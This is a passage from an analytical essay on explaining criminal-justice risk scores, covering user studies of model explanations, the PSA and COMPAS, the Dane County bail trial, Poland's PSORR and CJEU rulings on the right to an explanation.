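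Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment, and two further experiments support this. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they knew that a model existed, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. This time, showing the formula made errors neither harder nor easier to correct.

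The third experiment also allowed a better measure of how far people follow advice, called the weight of advice:

weight = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

A participant who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved a quarter of the way to the prediction, so the weight is 0.25. The average weight did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. It also made no significant difference whether the screen attributed the hidden model's predictions to a "Model" or a "Human Expert".

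In the fourth experiment, half of the 800 participants saw a red warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, showing the formula again made people worse at correcting the model's error, by about 0.35 standard deviations. The warning led people to correct more, and the difference between showing and hiding the formula was no longer significant. This is better evidence about the cause than the third experiment, which changed several parts of the procedure at once, because participants were randomly assigned to see the warning or not.

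In a pilot for the third experiment, people who had seen the two-feature formula on earlier apartments learned its weights and began to give first estimates close to the model's prediction before they saw that prediction. A judge who has used the same points score for a year may also have absorbed it, in which case the judge's own view of a defendant is no longer an independent check on the score.

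These participants were lay people paid $1.00 to $2.50 for the task, and a judge knows far more about defendants than they knew about apartments. But the same type of error can occur in court. A points score might add 6 points for a missed court date even though the file shows that the defendant was in hospital that day. The judge has to notice the hospital record, and a screen full of points may draw attention away from it.

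### Data scientists and the plots they use

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested data scientists on SHAP plots, a post-hoc explanation of a boosted model, and on the graphs of an additive model, which is interpretable by design. Both models used the same American census data to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, and they were about equally accurate.

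Before the test, the researchers planted the kinds of faults that data scientists had told them they encounter at work. For a tenth of the high earners, for example, they replaced the person's age with 38, the average. Both kinds of plot then showed a spike in predicted income at 38. They also split federal employees into three categories with different names but the same meaning.

Eleven data scientists explored the data with one of the tools and answered questions related to each fault. On average, they recognised 2.5 of the six faults. Four noticed that something was wrong with age 38, and one noticed the duplicate categories. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One saw the spike, could not explain it, and concluded that it made sense because the plot showed it so clearly. Another trusted SHAP partly because so many people use it.

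Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and also tested whether the content of an explanation matters. About half saw the real charts, and the rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least influential features appeared most important. The rearranged charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but did not significantly reduce their confidence that the explanation was reasonable or their willingness to deploy the model. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as ready for deployment.

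Compared with SHAP users, users of the additive model read the charts more accurately, found the work less tiring, and were more sceptical of the model when the charts were scrambled. This is some of the most direct evidence that readable models are easier to use correctly. But the two software packages used different charts as well as different methods, so a better SHAP chart might close part of the gap. Few users of either tool could correctly say what the charts displayed, even with a tutorial beside them.

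If data scientists take a SHAP chart at face value, a judge is unlikely to realize without help that its numbers divide up the difference between the model's prediction and an average prediction, or that they may be in log-odds.

### What explanations add to advice

Explanations could still improve decisions on average, even if people sometimes misread them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The paper reports every difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

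| Comparison | Pooled g | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with AI, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in tasks where people choose between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

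The negative figures have attracted attention because they suggest that letting either the person or the AI decide alone would often be better. A court cannot freely choose that option, since the judge has to keep the decision. The first figure is more relevant to a court, and it is encouraging. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means that the average person with AI advice scores higher than about 74% of people without it.

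That gain comes from the advice, since neither an explanation of the AI's output nor a statement of its confidence significantly affected how well people and the AI performed together. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers spend less effort on such additions and more on how to divide the work between people and machines.

Their result does not prove that explanations are useless, because it pools every sort of explanation, and helpful and harmful ones could cancel out. The experiments also varied enormously, and there were too few to test whether explanations work for some kinds of AI and not for others. But if explanations reliably produced a large improvement, this many experiments would probably have shown it.

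How good people are without help seems to matter much more. In one set of experiments the review describes, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people managed 55%. Together they reached 69%, better than the people alone but worse than the AI alone. With photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73%, people scored 81%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the AI.

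It is unclear which of these situations a courtroom resembles. In Dressel and Farid's comparison, lay people and COMPAS were almost equally accurate at predicting reoffending, but the lay people read only a short description of each defendant, and a judge knows more than that. A randomised trial with a real judge has tested the effect of providing a risk score, but not how to explain one.

### Trust in an AI-assisted ruling

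People who receive a ruling have different needs from the person who makes it. In a 2026 study by University College Dublin's Smurfit business school and Trinity College Dublin, which UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release, summarises, 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked (a process explanation), some read how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and the rest got no explanation. They answered on scales from 1 to 7:

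| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (process), 4.33 (outcome) |

These changes are substantial for an explanation of a few sentences. But people who received an explanation still averaged below the midpoint of the scale on emotional confidence and above it on intention to appeal.

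*Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which ordinary people thought proceedings before an AI judge were less fair than proceedings before a human judge. The gap narrowed when the AI's decisions were easier to interpret, and also when the parties got a hearing. The gap seemed to come mainly from participants' beliefs about how accurate the outcome was and how thoroughly the judge had considered the case.

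A court might welcome fewer appeals, but defendants also use appeals to get mistakes corrected. If a ruling rests on someone else's pending charge, an explanation that mentions the charge should make the defendant more likely to appeal. The UK participants knew only that they had lost an imagined case, so their answers cannot show whether explanations discourage hopeless appeals, justified ones, or both.

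None of the three groups in the press release received a false or empty explanation, so the study cannot show whether the quality of the explanation mattered. Feeling respected by the court accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, which suggests that much of the effect could occur without a good explanation. A court can convey respect by taking the trouble to explain, and a defendant who cannot see the model cannot tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one.

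Other experiments partially support this suspicion. The data scientists shown scrambled charts stayed confident in the explanation, although they lost some confidence in the model. *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) cites studies in which people who read explanations became overconfident in their decisions, in one case even though the explanations contained no useful information. These findings are not enough to conclude that trust rises whatever the explanation contains. A direct test would use the UK design but give some participants an accurate explanation, some an empty one and some a wrong one, and would include rulings with a detectable mistake.

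### A legal expert reads the model's reasons

Subject experts can be much harder to convince. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) examines a language model trained to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. The model's input is the text of a case rather than a table of features, so an explanation consists of passages that supposedly led to the prediction.

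The researchers compared two methods of choosing the passages. MaRC learns which parts of a text it can blank out while the model still makes the same prediction. ISR runs LIME, integrated gradients and several other attribution methods on each case and keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most. The researchers measured faithfulness with two deletion tests, sufficiency (keeping only the passages) and comprehensiveness (removing them).

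They then took ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five on the right to a fair trial and five on private and family life. A legal expert saw only the passages and judged whether they supported finding a violation and whether they were enough to find one.

| Passages chosen by | Sufficiency (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Cases that failed both of the expert's tests |
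| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | 0.25 | 0.45 | not judged |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |

MaRC scored far above chance on faithfulness but failed to convince the expert in most cases. Many of the passages were fragments without a verb or a subject. For *Malayevy v. Russia*, ISR returned 25 fragments, more than half of which were a paragraph number with a word or two on either side.

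The model may have reacted to paragraph breaks and stray dates, in which case the explanation is faithful but the model relies on poor evidence. Or the method may have cut the text in the wrong places. ISR's sufficiency score was barely above chance, which suggests that ISR cut the text badly. For MaRC, the first possibility is harder to dismiss, although neither method ranked at the top in a further test where the model was retrained after the passages were removed.

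A second legal expert had chosen passages from the same ten cases by hand, and these were sufficient far more often than MaRC's. The expert chose fewer, longer passages, usually whole paragraphs in the order of events. They contained less text in total than MaRC's, so too little text overall does not explain why MaRC's passages were insufficient more often.

The ratings come from only one expert and ten cases, and Namazov and colleagues did not measure trust or ask anyone to make a decision. They also tested whether language models could replace the expert, which would allow a larger study. The best of three models reached an agreement of 0.40 with the expert, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with an uncertainty range of 0.05 to 0.71.

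A tool built on a table of facts would give readable reasons, such as "missed a court date: +0.10", rather than broken sentences. An expert can still question whether a reason supports the prediction and whether it is enough to justify it. A lawyer may accept that the missed date supports a prediction of high risk but deny that it is enough until they know why the defendant missed it.

For *AI and Transparency in Judicial Decision Making*, Dancy and Zalnieriute (2026) interviewed judges and lawyers about what courts have to communicate when they rely on predictive tools. They argue that such reliance is not always compatible with judicial transparency. Interviews are a good way to learn what professionals want from an explanation, but a poor guide to how they would use one. In the first apartment experiment, for instance, people who saw the short formula reported more confidence in the model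 than people whose eight-feature model was hidden, but they followed its predictions no more closely.

### Evidence for each option instead of a recommendation

Miller thinks the problem is giving recommendations at all. He compares a friend who always tells you what to do and then explains why with one who asks what you are considering and tells you the arguments for and against it. Most decision aids with explanations resemble the first friend, because the explanation justifies the machine's answer and offers little help to someone who doubts it.

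Miller draws on research showing that experts usually start with a few options that seem likely, look for evidence that supports or contradicts each one, and revise the list as they go. He argues that a recommendation interrupts this process by fixing their attention on one option, and that an explanation then gives them the extra task of judging the machine's reasoning when they wanted to know what is true of the case. He proposes that a tool should present the evidence for and against every option and let the person weigh it. He calls this "evaluative AI" and recommends it for decisions with serious consequences that people make rarely enough to have time for it.

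Some of the experiments fit Miller's diagnosis. In the apartment studies, the visible formula did not mislead people who made their own estimates first. Miller also describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that used similar measures, such as making people decide before they saw the AI's advice. These measures reduced the tendency to follow wrong advice a little more than ordinary explanations did. The pooled result that explanations make no significant difference to performance also gives his diagnosis limited support.

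Other results count against his remedy. On ordinary apartments, people would have done best by copying the model's prediction, so a tool that withheld it would have removed its most useful output. In the pooled experiments, combinations of people and AI fell furthest behind the AI alone where people performed worse than the AI, and his remedy would leave those people to weigh the evidence unaided, which they do badly. Buçinca and colleagues also found no significant gain in overall performance from their devices.

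Participants also liked the most effective devices least. When Miller described the two friends during a talk, all but three of more than 100 listeners preferred the one who gives evidence, but they had only heard a description and had not had to do the extra work. A foreign ministry with a week to decide whether to send an envoy could probably do that work, but a judge with a long list of bail hearings might not have the time.

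Miller's proposal also needs faithful evidence, so it has the same difficulties as attribution. A tool could print SHAP's positive shares as evidence for a high risk and its negative shares as evidence against. Under Version B of the invented court score, the tool would then list a missed date as evidence of risk for a defendant with no pending charge, although the score would be the same without the missed date.

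Even a correct list would cover only part of what Miller asks for. A judge chooses between options such as release, release with supervision, and bail, but a risk score predicts only whether the defendant will miss court. Giving evidence for and against each option would require estimating what the defendant would do under each one, and court records show only what earlier defendants did under the option a judge chose for them.

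## Risk scores in use in courts and prisons

Courts and prisons use both published and secret risk scores. A defendant can recalculate the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) by hand, but not COMPAS, because its owner keeps the weights secret. Poland's Ministry of Justice has refused to release even the list of factors behind PSORR, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, so outsiders cannot tell how simple it is. Of the three, the PSA has the best evidence on how judges use it. In a randomised trial in Wisconsin, judges' decisions matched its advice somewhat more often when they saw it, but defendants behaved no differently afterwards.

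### Scoring a defendant with the PSA

Consider an invented defendant aged 22, arrested for a nonviolent offence. He has a pending charge, no convictions and one missed court date from last year. The PSA's score for missing court uses four of its nine factors, with these points from the guide by the Laura and John Arnold Foundation:

| Factor | Possible points | This defendant |
| --- | --- | --- |
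| Pending charge at the time of arrest | 1 | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 | 0 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more | 2 |
| Missed court date more than two years ago | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 0 to 7 | 3 |

Court staff then look up the total in a conversion table. Totals of 0, 1 and 2 become scores of 1, 2 and 3. A total of 3 or 4 becomes 4, a total of 5 or 6 becomes 5, and a total of 7 becomes 6. This defendant scores 4 out of 6.

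The same facts count again in the other two scores. For a new arrest, he gets 2 points for being under 23, 3 for the pending charge and 1 for the missed date. The total is 6 out of a possible 13, which also converts to a 4. For a new violent arrest, he gets 1 point out of 7, below the 4 points at which the tool raises its "violence flag".

If the pending charge turns out to belong to someone else, the defendant's lawyer can work out the effect in seconds. The total for missing court drops from 3 to 2, and the score from 4 to 3. But if he also had an earlier conviction, the total would drop from 4 to 3 and the score would stay at 4. The final score is not additive like the points, because the conversion table gives some neighbouring totals the same score. Anyone with the table can see this, but a list of SHAP shares for the final score would not show it.

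The points depend on definitions that a defendant may also want to check. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), staff are to use only official records and ignore anything the defendant says in an interview. A missed court date counts only if the court responded, for example by issuing a warrant, and the defendant was not in jail at the time. It counts even if prosecutors later dropped the case.

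Some definitions vary from place to place. Suppose someone has pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and is awaiting sentence when the police arrest them again. Some courts treat the plea as the end of the case, so staff record a conviction, which adds 1 point to the new-arrest score. Others wait for the sentence, so staff record a pending charge, which adds 3 points. Both courts use the same formula, so readers can find this difference only in the manual.

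According to Stanford Law School (2019), the points in the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) come from the odds ratios of a logistic regression, rounded to make scoring easier and the tool more general. The PSA simplifies that regression considerably, because it adds points where the regression multiplies odds ratios. A reader can check the addition but can't tell from it how much the simplification reduced accuracy.

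### What outsiders know about COMPAS

COMPAS gives people scores from 1 to 10 for general and for violent reoffending. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce the formula for violent reoffending from the tool's documentation. It amounts to this:

score = −w₁·(age) − w₂·(age at first arrest) + w₃·(history of violence) + w₄·(vocation and education) + w₅·(history of noncompliance)

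The documentation does not give the weights. The last three inputs are subscales, which the software calculates from questionnaire answers and criminal records using a method the owner has not disclosed either. The software then adjusts the result to the local population to get a number from 1 to 10.

If the documentation is right, COMPAS is an additive model that might fit on a few pages. Rudin and colleagues call it complicated because its questionnaire has 137 items. Its developer, equivant, objects that most of those items do not affect the risk score, and Rudin and colleagues' own table of subscales supports this. The subscales for the general score cover 26 items, and those for the violence score also cover 26. Each score also uses the person's current age and age at first arrest.

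### ProPublica's two arguments about race

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compiled a database of people whom COMPAS had scored in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica did not have the formula, so it had to base its analysis on the scores.

One argument concerned the false positive rate, the share of people labelled high-risk among those who did not reoffend. This rate was higher for Black defendants than for white ones. According to Chohlas-Wood, the main objection is that different rates of reoffending can produce such a gap without any bias in the model.

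Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60% of those labelled high-risk reoffend, as do 20% of those labelled low-risk. In the first group, half the people are labelled high-risk. Of the 600 who do not reoffend, 200 have that label, a false positive rate of 33%. In the second group, only a quarter are labelled high-risk. Of the 700 who do not reoffend, 100 have that label, a rate of 14%. Each label corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups, yet people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be labelled high-risk if they are in the first group.

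Chohlas-Wood notes that the evidence of discrimination disappears if the test is instead whether people with the same score reoffend at the same rate. He adds that this does not prove the tool is fair, because conviction records can reflect unfair treatment. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder to ProPublica, also attributes the finding of bias to faulty statistics.

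ProPublica also fitted a logistic regression that predicted the COMPAS score from age, sex, criminal history and race. Race had a large weight even with the other features held constant. Rudin and colleagues reproduced that result but rejected the conclusion that the score depended on race itself, because the regression assumed that each year of age has the same effect.

They tested this assumption by looking at the people with the lowest raw score at each age. These people should have no criminal history, so their scores should depend almost entirely on age. If COMPAS treats age as its documentation states, the scores should lie on a straight line, but they lie on a curve. The general score drops by 0.056 a year up to the age of about 33, by 0.032 a year between 33 and 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

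Black defendants in the Broward data tend to be younger, so when the regression misstates the effect of age by fitting a straight line, it can make up for the error by giving weight to race. Rudin and colleagues therefore subtracted their age curve from each score and predicted the remainder with several kinds of model, with and without race as an input. Including race reduced the typical error by only about 1.5% to 3%. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

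Their objection to the regression is convincing, but their own conclusion is less so. Average error can improve only slightly even when there is a moderate difference between groups. They also had only 4 of the 26 items behind the general score, and none of the questions on work, education or drug use. One of those questions is how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage, and the answer could easily be related to race. They acknowledge that nobody outside the company can verify their reconstruction.

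ProPublica's regression was a surrogate model, and it failed in the same way as Rudin's hypothetical surrogate that uses race. A published formula would have shown which inputs COMPAS uses, but people would still have had to debate whether those inputs are fair. Rudin and colleagues illustrate this with a completely transparent model that uses only age and is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

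ProPublica published its data, which allowed others to find mistakes in it. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) plotted defendants by the date of their COMPAS screening and found an important processing error in the files on reoffending within two years. Many researchers had already used the data to test definitions of fairness.

### Errors in single cases

Rudin and colleagues also list people with long or serious criminal records and very low COMPAS scores. One man whose history included cocaine trafficking and aggravated battery scored 1, the lowest possible. They suspect that inputs were missing or mistyped because, as they understand the formula, almost nothing could lower the score of someone with such a record. Without the actual formula, they cannot rule out that the software worked as intended.

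After the parole board turned him down, a prisoner named Glenn Rodríguez found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form. He could see the inputs and prove the mistake, but he could not show that it had changed his score, so he could not get the decision changed. With a published points score, he could have corrected the entry and recalculated the total.

Publishing a risk score does not prevent clerks from entering the wrong data. Rudin and colleagues describe a case in California involving a simple, transparent score. Someone entered too short a criminal history for a defendant, the court released him, and he murdered a bystander before his trial. A readable score makes such an error easy to find, but only if someone checks the entries against the defendant's file.

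### Poland's PSORR

Poland's prison service, Służba Więzienna, presents PSORR (Advanced Recidivism Risk Assessment System) as the country's first fully computerised tool for assessing the risk of reoffending, and says it makes planning for prisoners more precise and objective. According to UA.News' *In Poland, refusal to disclose recidivism risk algorithm challenged*, which relays reports by the Polish outlets RMF24 and Rzeczpospolita, the program automatically writes a forecast that a prison educator previously prepared. The forecast may affect whether a prisoner gets temporary leave or early release.

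In December 2025, the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights asked the justice minister for the system's source code, the list of factors, their weights and the expert opinions behind the system. The ministry refused, and the foundation challenged the refusal in an administrative court. UA.News reports the complaint but no ruling.

An earlier dispute with the same ministry suggests such a case can take a long time. In 2018, Poland began using a program that assigns court cases to judges at random, and critics doubted that it was random. The Moje Państwo Foundation's *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021) reports that the foundation won access to the algorithm after four years of litigation. That program does not score people, so the court may weigh the arguments for secrecy differently this time.

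The people who work with PSORR can judge it only by its results. Tomasz Guminiak, who heads the penitentiary division of the district court in Opole, told reporters that the report does not bind the court and that judges should read it critically. He has seen cases in which the program gave a negative forecast and the prison's director a positive opinion. In such cases, a judge cannot find out whether the program used a fact that the director missed, or the other way round.

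Monika Gorzonych, a lawyer in Katowice, objects to the scale running from 20% to 100% because she considers some of her clients' risk to be zero. No real person's risk is exactly zero, but a scale that starts at 20% would overstate the risk for any group in which fewer than one in five reoffend. A statistician with the formula and past outcomes could check how often that happens.

### The trial in Dane County

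*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a stricter test of the PSA, a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At a first hearing after an arrest, a judge (locally called a commissioner) chose between a signature bond, a signed promise to return, and cash bail. Clerks calculated the PSA for every case. If the case number ended in an even digit, the judge received a printout with the scores, a recommendation, and the criminal history and age used to calculate them. Otherwise the judge decided without the printout. In both groups, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and could hear from the lawyers.

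The first published analyses cover 1,891 cases from the first year. The score hardly changed how many people got cash bail, which was 25% without it and 26% with it. It changed which people got it, as the counts from Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, and its earlier preprint show:

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
| --- | --- | --- |
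| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge set cash bail where the PSA recommended it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Judge set cash bail where the PSA recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

The increase in agreement of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) is unlikely to be due to chance. But the judge still used the formal power to disregard the PSA, rejecting nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail even with the printout in hand.

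It is harder to measure whether the decisions became more accurate. A judge can err by setting bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, or by giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a new offence. Court records never show the first kind of error.

Ben-Michael and colleagues solve this by using the randomisation. Because the case number decided who got a printout, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Call that share s. The rate of unnecessary bail is s minus the share whom the judge released on a signature bond and who did stay out of trouble. The value of s is unknown, but it cancels when one group is subtracted from the other:

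change in errors = change in (released, new offence) − change in (released, no new offence)

In Imai and colleagues' counts, the share of defendants who were released on a signature bond and committed a new offence was 1.07 percentage points lower with the PSA, and the share who were released and did not was 0.67 points higher. The error rate was therefore 1.74 points lower with the PSA, but this simple comparison has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for differences between cases, and also found no significant change. Seeing the score did not make the judge noticeably better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

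They also estimated what would have happened if the court had followed every recommendation. The trial did not test this, so they could only calculate a range, but every value in it implied substantially more unnecessary bail. A court that considers one unnecessary bail decision at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a new offence should prefer the judge. Below that ratio, the data did not show whether the judge or following every recommendation was better.

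### Why the score made so little difference

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, based on all 30 months of cases and a two-year follow-up. The PSA still changed judges' decisions. Among people with a score of 5 for a new arrest, 45% got a signature bond when the judge had the PSA and 58% when the judge did not. But 28% of defendants in the PSA group committed a new offence, against 27% in the other group. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

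Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, both best guesses. The PSA may have predicted poorly in Dane County, where defendants scored as high risk for missing court did so only modestly more often than those scored as low risk. Bail may also have had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail, so better-informed bail decisions could not have prevented much misbehavior.

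Both problems can arise however readable the score is. If a 2 and a 5 stand for nearly the same risk, a judge who understands how every point was assigned still learns little from the score. The trial gives each court reason not to assume that a readable formula is a good one, and to check the score against its own records.

*Triage Score* (2026) describes a similar PSA trial in four Utah counties, where judges made the first decision online from paper files, without a live hearing. Besides the score, they had less information than the judge in Dane County, so the score could plausibly influence them more.

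Non-randomised studies have found mixed results. Chohlas-Wood summarises three. In Virginia, risk scores appeared to reduce misconduct and incarceration. In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, release rates were higher after the county adopted the PSA, and misconduct did not rise. A study of Kentucky between 2009 and 2016 found limited evidence that the state's tool reduced incarceration, and no sign that its use affected racial groups unevenly. Courts often introduce a score together with other reforms, so a change in release rates afterwards may have another cause. APPR links better outcomes to the PSA "in combination with other pretrial improvements".

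### A score against no score

The Dane County trial compared a readable score with no score, so it cannot show whether judges would have done better or worse with an opaque model and a SHAP chart. The printout also combined the scores with a recommendation and a summary of the defendant's record, so the trial could not separate their effects on the judge.

A court could answer the question by again assigning cases at random, some to judges who see the points score and others to judges who see a boosted model with attributions. The two models would need to be about equally accurate, or differences in the results could reflect accuracy rather than readability. The researchers would also have to put known errors in some test files, outside real hearings, to see which version helps judges notice them.

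A trial comparing two ways of explaining a score would have to be large, because the difference between them is probably smaller than the difference between giving a score and giving none. With about 945 cases in each group, the Dane County trial measured agreement with a standard error of 2.0 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 points, a court would need roughly 3,300 cases for each type of explanation.

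## What laws and courts require an explanation to contain

European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation mainly when a computer makes the decision, so a score that only advises a judge may fall outside it. But the EU's highest court treats a score as a decision if the person who receives it relies on it heavily. Where the right applies, the explanation must describe accurately what the model did and be short enough to understand. A points score can meet that standard more easily than a SHAP chart, but it explains only the score, and a court also needs to give reasons for its judgment.

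### When advice counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies only to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and that have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR forbids such decisions unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly agreed. Where it allows them, the person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". On a plain reading, Article 22 does not cover a case in which a judge looks at a score and then decides, so the right to that information becomes doubtful.

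SCHUFA, a German credit agency, similarly argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected the agency's argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the result.

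The CJEU was worried that if only the lender made a decision, the agency would owe the customer no explanation and the lender could not give one, because it generally did not know how the agency had calculated the score. The ruling also depends on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse in almost all cases, which is why the score counted as a decision (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

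The same score could therefore count as a decision in one courtroom and as advice in another. In the Dane County trial, the judge rejected nearly half of the PSA's recommendations for cash bail, which is far from following them in "almost all cases". But the rate of agreement alone doesn't show how strongly a judge draws on a score. The judge's decisions in that trial matched the recommendation about 70% of the time even when the judge had not seen it, because both relied on many of the same facts. Measuring the score's influence requires comparing decisions made with it and without it.

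The gap is less of a worry when a court's own staff calculate the score from a public table, because the court can explain both the score and the decision. The worry fully applies when the court buys a secret score such as COMPAS. On the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared AI systems that prepare decisions for people to credit agencies, according to DataGuidance's *HmbBfDI discusses impact of CJEU's credit scoring decision on AI*.

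The GDPR does not directly govern most of the tools in this field. A separate EU directive covers criminal courts, police and prisons when they process data to prevent or punish crime. The GDPR also protects only people, so a forecast of fighting in a country gives nobody a right to an explanation. The CJEU's credit cases are still useful because they contain the most detailed official account of what such an explanation should include.

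### The procedure "actually applied"

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, named in the case as CK, a contract worth €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment firm, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for the logic behind the rating, the firm said it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data. It also gave her a score that showed very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

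In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement, at least in a rough sense, because a firm cannot comply by giving a plausible account of some other calculation. If the firm had shown CK a different result from the one behind the refusal, it had to explain how it had reached the result behind the refusal.

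Telling a defendant that a score weights two factors equally reveals little about how the score would change without one of them. In the invented court score, Version B and the additive formula 0.10 + 0.15·x1 + 0.15·x2 both treat a missed court date and a pending charge equally, and each gives 0.40 to a defendant who has both. Without the pending charge, the score would be 0.10 under Version B and 0.25 under the additive formula.

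The CJEU also ruled that a company cannot just hand over a complex mathematical formula or describe every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a model does not excuse the company from explaining it. For example, a company using a model made of 1,000 trees would fail this test if it printed out all the trees or if it said there were too many to explain.

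An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed fuller disclosure, in which CK would receive the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. So that she could check the explanation, the firm would also have to list scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The CJEU did not adopt this list. It required an explanation from which CK could understand which of her data the firm had used. The CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The matching paragraph of the judgment does not contain that phrase, and the press release is not binding, but it is hard to see how anyone could explain a procedure without saying how the data were used.

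The CJEU suggested that a counterfactual explanation could be enough for a credit profile like CK's. It would tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The ruling permits this form of explanation but does not require it, and the court left the Vienna judges to decide whether it would suffice.

### Version B under the court's wording

Suppose that Version B fell under this right, and that the defendant with both marks asked for an explanation. He could receive any of these:

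| Explanation | What he reads | Which data did the model use? | What would a change do? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP list | Average 0.175, missed date +0.1125, pending charge +0.1125 | Shown | Not shown |
| Counterfactual | Without the pending charge: 0.10. Without the missed date: 0.10 | Shown | Shown |
| Published rule | 0.40 with both marks, otherwise 0.10 | Shown | He can work it out |

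The SHAP list identifies the correct data, but the share of 0.1125 greatly understates how much he would gain by disproving the charge. The CJEU explained that the right to an explanation exists mainly so that people can give their view of a decision and contest it, and the SHAP list serves that purpose badly. With conditional SHAP, the list could even misrepresent the procedure by including a fact that the formula never uses.

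The counterfactual does what the court suggested and works very well for this defendant. It works less well for someone with neither mark, whose score stays at 0.10 if either entry changes alone. Given a list of single changes, this person would likely conclude that nothing on file affects the score. Reporting combined changes would fix this, but a score with nine yes/no factors has 511 combinations of changes, and a company that chose which to report could leave out the awkward ones.

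The CJEU rejected the bare disclosure of a complex formula because people cannot understand it. That objection doesn't seem to apply to Version B, whose published rule takes one sentence. A longer points score such as the PSA probably needs additions, such as a printed sum for the defendant and the definition of a missed court date. With these, a published rule seems to fit the court's wording best, because the defendant learns the procedure itself and can work out the effect of any change, including one that nobody thought to list.

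In all of these cases he learns only how a change would affect the score. He cannot learn from the formula or the software whether a score of 0.10 would have changed a decision made by a person.

### Who checks an explanation of a secret model

CK could not tell whether the firm's account of its formula was true. The Vienna court feared that companies could give false explanations without anyone noticing. The firm claimed that any further details were a trade secret.

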